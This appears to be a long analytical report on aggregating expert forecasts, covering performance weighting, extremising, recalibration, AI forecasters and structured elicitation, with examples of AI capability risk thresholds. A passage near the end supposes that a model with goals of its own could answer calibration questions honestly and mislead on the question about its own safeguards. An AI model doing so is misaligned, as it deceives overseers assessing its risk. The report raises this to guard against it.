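*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) uses a coin example to show how testing on left-out results can make performance weighting look worse than it is. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. Each expert's weight depends on how probable they considered the results. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets 80% of the weight, so the combined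 chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the missing tail gets only a 32% chance. Whichever toss is left out, its actual result gets 32%. Over all ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast therefore gives the results a probability about 87 times lower than the equal-weighted forecast does, although the two forecasts would be identical on new tosses.

The bias accounts for only part of the loss. An organiser who had seen only those nine tosses would give one expert 80% of the weight. The next toss would be heads about as often as tails, so the forecast would give the actual result a 68% chance half the time and a 32% chance the other half. The geometric average of those two probabilities is 47%, slightly worse than the 50% from equal weights. Weights that change a lot because of one question therefore do some harm even in a fair test. In a study of atmospheric dispersion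 with 23 seeds, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which single seed was removed.

Cooke's own test used the 13 studies with at least 16 seeds that his software could read. He set the weights on one half of the seeds and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 tests, which would happen about once in 800 times by chance. He later identified a possible bias in this test also. For a given overall record, someone who was lucky on one half of the seeds must have done worse on the other, so people who gain weight on one half may tend to do worse when tested on the other. This would make performance weighting look worse than it is, but Cooke had not measured the effect in real studies.

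Other researchers got mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review two papers by Lin and Cheng, who also removed one seed at a time. Performance weighting did significantly better than equal weighting across 28 studies, but the difference was not significant across 40. Colson and Cooke also found that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differed greatly from those in the original database, so neither result is secure.

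### Every possible split

In *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tested every split of the seed variables into training and test sets rather than choosing one. Ten seeds can be split in 1,022 ways if each set has at least one, and 17 seeds in 131,070 ways. Performance weighting did better on average than equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies. Its combined score, the product of calibration and information, was typically more than twice that of equal weighting.

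The performance-weighted median was also closer to the true value in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions came from only 62 studies and reused the same experts and seeds many times. The studies weren't all independent either, because Eggstaff and colleagues divided some large studies into parts that shared experts. After Colson and Cooke removed those parts and any overlap with their own data, 40 studies remained, and performance weighting did better in 31 of them.

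Performance weighting beat equal weighting regardless of how many seed questions were used to set the weights. But Eggstaff and colleagues also found that it may lose this advantage above a certain number of seed questions. This is surprising, because more seed questions should make it easier to identify the best experts. Few studies had that many, so the decline may be an accident of those studies and is weak evidence for asking fewer questions.

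### The 33 later studies

Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were better documented and more alike than the early ones. Each had four to 21 experts. Equal weighting beat performance weighting in-sample in only one study, which had four experts and concerned child health insurance in Nebraska.

Out-of-sample, the result depended on how many seeds set the weights. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean that the two methods had equal combined scores:

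| Seeds used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weighting did better | Typical ratio of its score to equal weighting's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 1.53 |
| All, tested on the same seeds | 32 of 33 | 3.36 |

Colson and Cooke prefer the 80% split because the weights are then fairly stable and close to those a real study would use. By chance alone, performance weighting would do better in 26 or more studies only about one time in 1,000. Of the nine splits they tried, the 80% split is also one of the two most favourable to performance weighting by number of studies won. Still, performance weighting won more than half of the studies at every split.

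The drop from 3.36 to 1.44 is the out-of-sample penalty. Most of the apparent advantage came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Results also varied a lot between studies. On the 80% split, performance weighting scored less than half as high as equal weighting in a study of surgery in San Diego, where it had clearly won in-sample, but more than seven times as high in a study of flight crew errors.

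At the 80% split, the performance-weighted combination had 75% of equal weighting's calibration score but twice its information score. It scored higher overall because its narrower ranges more than made up for its slightly worse calibration, so a ratio of 1.44 does not mean that its estimates were 44% more accurate.

For many uses, that is a good trade. In a later set of 49 studies, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. But these averages come from small groups of held-back seeds, often only two, which are too few to measure much about rare extremes. Those extremes matter to an AI company that takes precautions when the chance of a dangerous capability exceeds 4.8%. If the combined range is too narrow at the top, the company may skip a precaution it needed. Before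 relying on a better overall score, it should check how often true values landed above the combination's 95% quantile.

The quality of the best expert predicted performance weighting's success better than any other factor Colson and Cooke examined. The typical ratio was 1.54 in studies where the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and 1.14 in studies where no expert did. The number of experts and the number of seeds made no clear difference.

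### Are the differences between experts more than luck?

Performance weighting can beat equal weighting only if experts' scores reflect lasting differences in skill, rather than a good day or questions that happened to suit them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested whether they do, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

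Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of each panel. A shuffled "expert" might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second. If the real experts' scores differed only by chance, they would look much like the shuffled experts' scores. Cooke and colleagues repeated the shuffle 1,000 times per panel and compared the two sets of scores.

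In 20 of the 49 real panels, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such panels. Even so, Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about one panel in five.

The very low scores were harder to reproduce by shuffling than the very high ones. Some people consistently give ranges that are too narrow or err in the same direction, and shuffling spreads their mistakes across the group. There is therefore stronger evidence that the scores identify the worst judges in a group than that they identify the best.

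Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that equal weighting can match performance weighting only if the differences between people are due to luck. That does not follow, because people can differ in skill while a short record measures the differences too poorly to produce useful weights. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a plain average does as well as more elaborate weights, and they usually blame errors in estimating the weights. The shuffling test also uses answers from one study, so it cannot show that the same people will be better next year or on another kind of question.

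The direct comparison is more relevant to whether weights help. On the 80% split, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, with a typical ratio of 1.63. The ratio was about 2.0 in studies where one expert got all the weight and 1.4 in the others.

### How much weighting improves a best guess

Cooke and colleagues also evaluated best guesses, using the plain average of the experts' medians as the baseline. They report that the median of the pooled distribution improved on this baseline by 65% with item-specific performance weights and by 46% with equal weights.

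These percentages are easy to misread because they come from ratios of errors. The baseline's error was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one, so the medians reduced the error by about 39% (1 − 1/1.65) and 32% (1 − 1/1.46). The 58% and 43% in Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, would likewise mean reductions of about 37% and 30% if they come from ratios of the same kind.

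Most of the benefit came from pooling whole distributions, which requires no seeds. Moving from equal to performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the comparison appears to use the same seeds to set the weights and to measure the errors.

One of the questions shows why pooling helps. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. A few high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200 with or without performance weighting.

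### A case with a modest gain

Hemming and colleagues, who had no stake in the classical model, tried it on forecasts they had collected about the Great Barrier Reef. They had randomly divided the 58 respondents into eight groups, which let them compare several panels on the same questions.

The median combined score across the groups was 0.41 with equal weights, 0.50 with optimised global weights and 0.60 with optimised item-specific weights. The calibration scores were all 0.36, so the improvement again came from narrower ranges. For best guesses, some groups did worse with optimised weights than their median member did alone.

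These results are in-sample, so the true gain was probably smaller. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve a group's estimates but are not guaranteed to, and they leave it to decision-makers to judge whether the effort is justified.

The team struggled to find questions about the reef whose answers would be known within three to six months, and found the scoring software difficult and slow to use. Cooke and colleagues accept that measuring performance takes time and a capable analyst, but point out that most of the work in any good study goes into writing clear questions, which organisers should do anyway.

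Hemming and colleagues see the main value of seeds in checking the result. An organiser can score the equally weighted combination on the seeds to find out whether its ranges are any good, which is useful even if the organiser keeps the equal weights.

### When weighting should pay in an AI company

None of the 49 studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi list concerns AI, so a company has to judge whether the conditions that made weighting work elsewhere hold for its own staff. Weighting should help when some people are reliably better than others, when there are enough relevant seed questions to identify them, and when people make different mistakes. A panel of 10 to 20 colleagues only partly meets these conditions.

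Colleagues may differ less in skill than outside experts do, because they use the same models, read the same internal results and hear each other's opinions. Their differences could look like luck, as they do in one panel in five. But researchers do differ in how much they use a model and how readily they admit uncertainty, and those who give narrow ranges probably keep doing so from one release to the next. A company can check by running the shuffling test on its own records, although with one small panel the test would detect only large differences.

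Performance weighting also needs enough seed questions to tell skill from luck. Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten. Excluding experts with calibration scores below 0.05 doesn't reliably solve this, because the overconfident expert still passes 46% of the time with ten seeds. If eight of 16 researchers were this overconfident, three or four of them would probably keep their weight.

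Seed questions cannot reliably detect smaller differences in calibration. Cooke finds that even 50 of them cannot distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. A company is therefore unlikely to learn which of its good judges is best.

The 2018 study of melting ice sheets suggests how performance weights could behave at a company, because its 20 experts and 16 seed questions are close to what a company might manage. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights separately for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them went from no weight in some sets to all of it in others. A company whose decision depended on which three questions it left out would have trouble defending the weights to its staff or to a regulator.

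Frequent model releases help performance weighting by supplying more seed questions. Cooke's rule of thumb is that 20 seeds are enough to separate well-calibrated experts from severely overconfident ones. By Calleo's estimate, ten closely related seeds about one model may be equivalent to only about six independent ones. Four releases would still supply about 24, assuming that the same people answer each time and that the surprises in one release are unrelated to those in the next. If AI progress exceeds expectations for a whole year, the same optimists may score well on all four releases.

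Performance weighting also depends on having at least one expert who deserves more weight. In a study of surgery for obstetric fistula, all eight experts scored poorly. When Cooke based the weights on one or two seed questions, performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 trials, perhaps because one or two lucky answers could give a poor expert most of the weight.

Shared errors may be the biggest obstacle to performance weighting. Suppose that eight of 16 researchers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the other eight make errors twice as large. The plain average of their best guesses has a typical error of 4.0 points. The best possible weights, which count each of the more accurate researchers four times as much as each of the others, reduce it by 20%, to 3.2 points. Now suppose that everyone also underestimates the model by 10 points. The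 typical errors become 10.8 points with equal weights and 10.5 with the best weights, an improvement of about 2%. Giving all the weight to one of the more accurate researchers would raise the typical error to 14.1 points.

Past forecasts of AI test scores had large errors of this kind, and colleagues with common information are likely to share them. Finding the right weights would help a company little on such questions. It would help more on questions where its researchers disagree widely because some know the work much better than others.

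A sensible starting point is to pool everyone's full distributions with equal weights and to ask seed questions with every release. Once there are 20 or more seed questions, the company could drop people whose records are clearly poor and weight the rest equally. The evidence on very low scores supports this, but the comparisons above tested optimised weights, so they do not show how much the simpler rule would gain.

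The company could also run a test that most fields cannot, by setting the weights on past releases, applying them to forecasts about the next one, and comparing the result with equal weighting once the outcomes are known. This avoids arguments over how to split the seed questions, but it is slow. If performance weighting really does better on 79% of releases, the same share as in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the company would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result after 12 releases. At the pace of Anthropic's first three surveys, 12 releases would take more than two years, so companies would learn sooner by pooling their records.

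## Other ways to combine judgements, and how to correct an error everyone shares

A company that surveys its researchers for the first time has no track records to weight them by, so it needs a rule that works on the answers alone. The common rules can give very different results for the same answers, and none reliably removes an error that most of the group shares. Correcting such an error requires information from outside the group's current answers.

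### Five answers and four results

Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 70% that a new model can do an entry-level researcher's job. The mean is 25.4% and the median is 10%.

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the researchers' odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying the five researchers' odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.179, which is a probability of about 15%.

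Organisers can also extremise the result, which means pushing it away from 50%, by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the odds fall from 0.179 to 0.076, and the probability falls to about 7%.

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.4% | One researcher is probably right, but nobody knows which |
| Median | 10% | The extreme answers are probably mistakes |
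| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | Everyone has much the same evidence and reads it with some random error |
| The same, extremised by 1.5 | 7% | Each researcher has some evidence that the others lack |

The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to one person's answer. If the lowest answer drops from 2% to 0.1%, the mean and median hardly move, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 15% to 9%. An answer of 0% would make it zero. The median depends heavily on the middle answers, though. Without the researcher who said 10%, the median would be 22.5%.

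All four results are above 4.8%, the threshold at which the company in the earlier example takes a precaution. Extremising with a power of 2 instead of 1.5 would give 3%, so the company would skip the precaution. It should therefore choose the combining rule and the power before it sees any answers.

### Overlapping evidence

The right amount of extremising depends on how much the researchers' evidence overlaps. Suppose two researchers start at 50%, and each reaches 80% after running a test. If they ran the same test, the combined answer should stay at 80%. If they ran unrelated tests, each test multiplied the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%.

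Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with three equally common situations, in which an event has a 10%, 50% or 70% chance of happening. One expert can recognise only the 70% situation and says 30% in the other two. Another can recognise only the 10% situation and says 60% in the other two. Both experts are perfectly calibrated, but their average answer is 20%, 45% or 65%, which is wrong in all three situations.

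Each of those averages is too close to 43%, the event's overall frequency, so pushing them away from 43% would help. The usual formula pushes averages away from 50% instead, which would lower the 45% when it should be raised.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages tend to be too moderate. Someone who should say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by up to 95, so random errors pull the mean towards the middle. The median largely avoids this problem. People also give more moderate forecasts because they know they lack some of the evidence. The group has more evidence than any one member, so its forecast should be more extreme than either the mean or the median of the individual forecasts.

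Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a form of extremising in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*. They used more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and their method beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* lists many studies in which such transformations improved individual or pooled forecasts.

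An AI company has less reason to extremise, because its researchers' evidence overlaps more than that of scattered volunteers.

The result of extremising also depends on the starting point. If the researchers all began with a 5% chance that any new model could do the job, their pooled 15% means the evidence raised their estimate. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 from that starting point gives about 25%, not 7%. A company that doesn't know where its researchers started, or how much evidence they share, is safer leaving the pooled answer unchanged.

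### Asking people to predict their colleagues' answers

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, is meant to find an informed minority without any track records. Organisers ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

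When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the method picks it even if most people said yes.

Suppose 20 researchers are asked whether a model could finish a certain project. They know from experience that if it could not, about 16 of them would say no. If it could, about 11 would still say no, because most of them have not seen the model's best work. Nobody is sure which case applies, so their predictions of how many will say no fall between 11 and 16. If 11 then say no, that is fewer than the group predicted, so the method's answer is that the model could finish the project.

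Prelec and colleagues tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and artwork prices. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

Those questions already had answers, and some respondents had good reason to know them. If no researcher has seen the decisive evidence about a model, there is no informed minority to find. The method is also less reliable in small groups. With 20 people, chance alone would often move the count by two or three votes, about the size of the gap the method needs to detect. A company could use a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to ask the minority what they have seen, without letting it settle the question.

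### Weighting people by what they add

Contribution weighting needs some past results, but it uses them differently from the classical model. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) measure each person's contribution by how much worse the group's average would have scored without them. They drop everyone whose average contribution is zero or negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

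Suppose the five probabilities above were forecasts of an event that later happened. The mean of 25.4% has a Brier score of 0.56. Without the researcher who said 70%, the mean would be 14.25% and the score 0.74, so this person improved the group's score by 0.18. Without the researcher who said 2%, the score would be 0.47, so that person made it worse by 0.08. The organisers would average these differences over many events.

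This method gives more weight to people who are right when their colleagues are wrong. It gives little weight to an accurate researcher who always agrees with the group, because that person adds little to it.

In Budescu and Chen's study of 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, contribution weights did better than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The same was true for economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) found that contribution weighting still worked well with fewer people and shorter records.

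Both datasets had far more forecasts than an AI company is likely to have. If the company's only record is one year of unexpectedly fast progress, the researchers who gave the highest forecasts will have the largest contributions. Contribution weighting therefore needs varied seed questions as much as Cooke's method does.

### Sixteen colleagues can be worth fewer than two

The formula for the effective number of seed questions also applies to researchers. If the errors of 16 researchers have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average from 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6 researchers with independent errors.

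If each person's typical error is 20 points, the average of 16 independent people has a typical error of 5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is about 16 points. Doubling the group to 32 raises the effective number of independent people only to 1.63, while keeping 16 people and halving the correlation to 0.3 raises it to 2.9. The company therefore gains more by finding people with different evidence than by surveying more people who have read the same reports.

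Weighting cannot remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Suppose three researchers estimate the share of a project's steps that a model will complete, with medians of 20%, 30% and 45%, and the true answer is 60%. Each researcher gives at least a 50% chance that the answer is 45% or lower. If no weight is negative, any weighted average of those chances is also at least 50%, so the pooled median cannot be above 45%.

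Extremising can move a probability outside the range of the individual answers, but often in the wrong direction. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8.6% chance to the gold-medal mathematics result that AI later achieved. Extremising by 1.5 would have lowered it to 2.8%.

### Correcting a group by its past errors

Recalibration can move an estimate outside the range of everyone's answers, because it uses the group's past errors. Suppose a group's median estimates of what share of the steps the last three models would complete were 20%, 30% and 40%, and the models completed 31%, 50% and 55%. In odds, the results were 1.8, 2.3 and 1.8 times the estimates, or about double on average. If the group's median for the next model is 50%, or odds of 1, the organisers double the odds to 2 and get 67%.

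Working in odds keeps the corrected figure below 100%. Adding the average shortfall of about 15 points would turn an estimate of 90% into an impossible 105%.

Political scientists have tried this on real forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors US democracy, regularly asks experts how likely various political events are. Little's paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 events that would have been bad for democracy, with an average of 254 forecasts each. The experts gave them an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened.

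Little fitted a curve to show how often events with a given median forecast had happened, and used it to correct the forecasts. A median of 50% became 14%, and 70% became 41%. Very high medians hardly changed, because 13 of the 16 events with medians above 75% did happen. The average Brier scores were:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
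| Median forecast | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Correcting the forecasts helped more than pooling them, as one would expect when most of the group makes the same mistake. The figures probably overstate the benefit of the correction, because Little seems to have tested the curve on the same events used to fit it.

The curve is also least certain in the middle. Only 13 events had medians between 50% and 75%, and the other figures imply that about one of them happened. If a few of those events had turned out differently, the corrected 41% could have changed considerably.

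All 69 events were bad. Little calls the error pessimism, but the experts might also overestimate the chance of dramatic good news, and there were too few questions about good news to check. An AI company has the same problem if it asks researchers only whether models will reach impressive scores. It also needs some questions on which a high answer means the researcher expects a model to fail.

In its July 2026 survey, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applied this kind of correction to new forecasts. The corrected forecasts put the probability that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede at 14%, close to the 17% from forecasters on Metaculus.

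The experts also estimated a 27% chance that the winner would not take office on time if a losing candidate refused to concede. Bright Line Watch thought this was probably too high as well, but did not adjust it because it had no past forecasts of that type to base a correction on. An AI company that has scored its researchers only on forecasts of test results has the same problem when it asks them whether a model can do a job.

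### When last year's correction overshoots

A correction assumes that the group will make the same error again. In Bright Line Watch's October 2024 survey, the experts gave bad events an average probability of 44%, almost the same as the overall average, but only 11% happened. Halving every forecast would have worked for the full set of events, but would have left that survey's average at 22%, twice the share that happened.

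People also learn from their mistakes. Suppose the researchers in the example above hear that they underestimated the last three models and raise their median from 50% to 67%. If the organisers still double the odds as planned, the final estimate becomes 80%, because both groups have corrected the same error.

To avoid this, organisers can collect estimates before they tell anyone about past errors, or give the feedback and apply no correction. They should also record which they did, because a later analyst needs to know this to calculate the right correction. New participants or a reworded question can also make an old correction wrong.

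With only a few past results, a partial correction is safer. Multiplying the odds by the square root of 2 instead of 2 would turn 50% into 59%. This removes less of the error if it persists, but distorts the estimate less if the error has gone. The organisers should publish both the uncorrected and corrected estimates and score them to see whether the correction still helps.

A correction also needs to stay within the kind of question it came from. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate how much it helps with practical work, so a correction based on test-score forecasts could make an estimate of staff productivity worse.

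### AI forecasters as panel members

Adding members who reason differently from the company's staff can also reduce shared error. AI forecasting systems, which search for information and combine several model-generated forecasts, are now good enough to consider adding.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions.

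Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, which is not how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. *Not So Fast* also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, which suggests copying. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten those prices, which counts against both sides.

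A system that does well partly by using market prices could do much worse on private questions about an unreleased model, because those questions have no market price.

The best systems also come close to the best people in other competitions. In the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, a system from the company Preseen came third out of more than 1,200 entrants in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers these contests more like exhibitions than strict comparisons.

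Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

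Adding more AI systems does not always help. In the Metaculus test from spring 2026, the best system alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored about 2 points below. Larger teams, which included weaker systems, did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 systems scored 12 points below the professionals.

### Where AI forecasters share our errors

AI forecasters have so far made the same mistake about AI as human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. Adding AI forecasters to a panel of researchers would not have corrected that error.

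AI systems may be more useful for finding evidence. Bright Line Watch compared three of them with Metaculus forecasters on political questions. On one question, the forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Two of the systems gave at least 99%, because they had found a former vice admiral whose candidacy already met the question's terms. The organisers then resolved the question as yes.

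The systems can also misread a question very confidently. When asked whether any state would lose an existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, the three systems gave probabilities of 5%, 61% and 98%. Bright Line Watch found the evidence behind the high answers insufficient to resolve the question. An organiser should therefore read an AI forecaster's reasons before adding its forecast to the pool, and show any new evidence to the human members.

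Alexander reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Whether a model can do a researcher's job depends partly on what counts as good research. An AI forecaster's success at predicting elections or interest rates is weak evidence that it can judge what good research is.

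### Simulated experts in risk models

Some researchers use language models to simulate experts when estimating risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. Human and simulated experts estimate how a model's score on a security test would change the chance of success at each step. A computer then samples from these estimates many times to get a range for the total harm.

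The analysts can ask simulated experts about many more steps than a human panel would have time for. But a simulated expert that overestimates one step is likely to overestimate the others, and most risk models treat the steps as independent. An attack with three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 12.5% chance overall if the steps are independent, but a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together.

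Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and gaining confidence where they agree. That works only if the risk models make different errors. If the same language model supplied the numbers for all of them, their agreement would add little confidence.

### Models that assess themselves or their successors

An AI company's most convenient extra panel member is its own latest model, which can read confidential results without the company sending them to anyone else. But the model would then help decide whether it, or a successor trained in much the same way, needs stronger safeguards. It may have learned the company's earlier conclusions in training, and it may miss weaknesses it shares with its successor.

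The safety policy also exists partly because a model might pursue goals of its own. Such a model could answer the seed questions accurately and the target question misleadingly, just as a person with a stake in the result could. Anthropic has already given its models a small part in these assessments. Claude wrote the summaries of failures that the company published for Mythos Preview. People checked those summaries, which is easier than checking a probability.

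Running the same model several times creates a simpler problem. Suppose the company adds three runs of one AI forecaster, each answering 3%, to the five researchers at the start of this section. The median falls from 10% to 4%, low enough for the company to skip the precaution. If the three runs count as one member, the median is 7.5%, and the company takes the precaution.

A company that wants AI members should therefore count all runs of one model as a single member, and prefer a model from another developer where confidentiality allows. It should score AI members on results that appeared after their training data ends, because they may have memorised earlier ones. It should also calculate the pooled estimate with and without the AI members. If the decision depends on a model's assessment of itself or its successor, the company should decide without that assessment.

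## When structured elicitation beats informal consensus

Every rule for combining judgements needs individual answers. In an ordinary meeting, people often arrive with different estimates and leave with one shared view, without anyone recording what each person thought beforehand. In experiments, structured elicitation, in which people give private estimates before and after a discussion, has usually been at least as accurate as a meeting, but often only slightly better. It also takes time that a company preparing a release may not have.

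### What happens in an ordinary meeting

Suppose five researchers meet to estimate what share of a project's steps a new model will complete. The first speaker says 15%, and the others adjust from that figure instead of starting from their own. If the first speaker also runs the team, a junior colleague whose own estimate is 80% may say 40%, or say nothing. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) lists pressure to conform, dominant personalities, and a tendency to decide quickly and follow a single line of thought among the known faults of meetings.

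Hemming and colleagues note that age, experience and a good reputation among peers rarely identify the person who will outperform the group, so deferring to senior people may not improve accuracy.

Facts that everyone already knows are also more likely to come up in meetings. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to ten people comes up about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while one known to a single person comes up 30% of the time, even if it comes from a transcript of the model's worst failure.

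Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, treat the outcome of a discussion as a weighted average. If the most influential person's estimate is *H*, the others' average is *L*, and that person has a share *C* of the influence, the group ends up at

*C* × *H* + (1 − *C*) × *L*.

Suppose the five researchers' private estimates are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 80%, for a mean of 30%. If the researcher at 15% has half the influence and the other four share the rest equally, the group ends up at 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 33.75, or about 24%. This is more accurate than the mean if the true answer is 20%, but less accurate if it is 50%.

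Four of the five researchers gave estimates below the mean, so a dominant speaker will probably pull the group's estimate down. This helps when the truth is also below the mean, but does harm when a model is surprisingly capable and only one researcher has noticed.

The study tested this with 4,000 people recruited online, in groups of 20. In half of the groups, members chatted freely, and in the other half they saw only each other's numerical estimates. Free discussion made the average estimate more accurate in 69% of groups where most members' initial estimates were on the same side of the mean as the truth, but in only 40% of groups where most were on the other side. The most talkative members influenced their groups' estimates the most, but they were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

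Overall, discussion improved the average in 54% of groups and exchanging numbers improved it in 45%, neither clearly different from 50%. Exchanging numbers depended less on where the majority started, but in this experiment it was not clearly better than discussion even when the majority was wrong. The participants were strangers with no boss present, so the results may understate how far one person can sway a real team.

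### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Participants answer privately, often giving reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and comments, and participants answer again. The result is usually the median or mean of the last round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies, conducted between 2014 and 2024, about the future of AI.

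Delphi keeps people from intimidating each other, but it also stops them from asking quick questions. The nominal group technique is a compromise. As *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) describes it, members write down their ideas privately, explain them in turn, take a first vote, explain their votes, and then vote again after reflecting privately. Software teams use a lighter version, planning poker, to estimate how much work a task needs.

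IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Members study the question and answer privately, discuss each other's answers, then answer privately again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically. The discussion lets members share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, but they don't have to reach agreement.

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley created the Sheffield framework, which seeks agreement among experts. The experts first give private judgements, and a facilitator shows the resulting distributions to the group. The experts then discuss them and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the discussion.

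Reaching agreement as a group lets researchers use reasons that a formula ignores. If one researcher's low estimate rests on an outdated version of the model, the group can discount it, while an equally weighted average would count it in full. But reaching agreement also gives a dominant member another chance to prevail. A company with large differences in status among its researchers is safer with the IDEA protocol, as long as it also keeps the written reasons.

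### One round of IDEA on an AI risk

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, used IDEA in two studies in 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a two-hour online workshop on how much a language model would help a cybercrime group create malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without a model at 25%.

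The experts considered five hypothetical models. The organisers defined each by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They divided the experts into two groups, A and B, with colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Each task took 15 minutes:

1. For seven and a half minutes, each expert read about the task and entered a probability and a short reason.
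2. For five minutes, the group looked at everyone's answers and discussed them with a moderator.
3. In the last two and a half minutes, each expert entered a final probability.

The fourth task had taken the fastest human team about four hours. These were the estimates for a model that could solve it:

| Expert | Group | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
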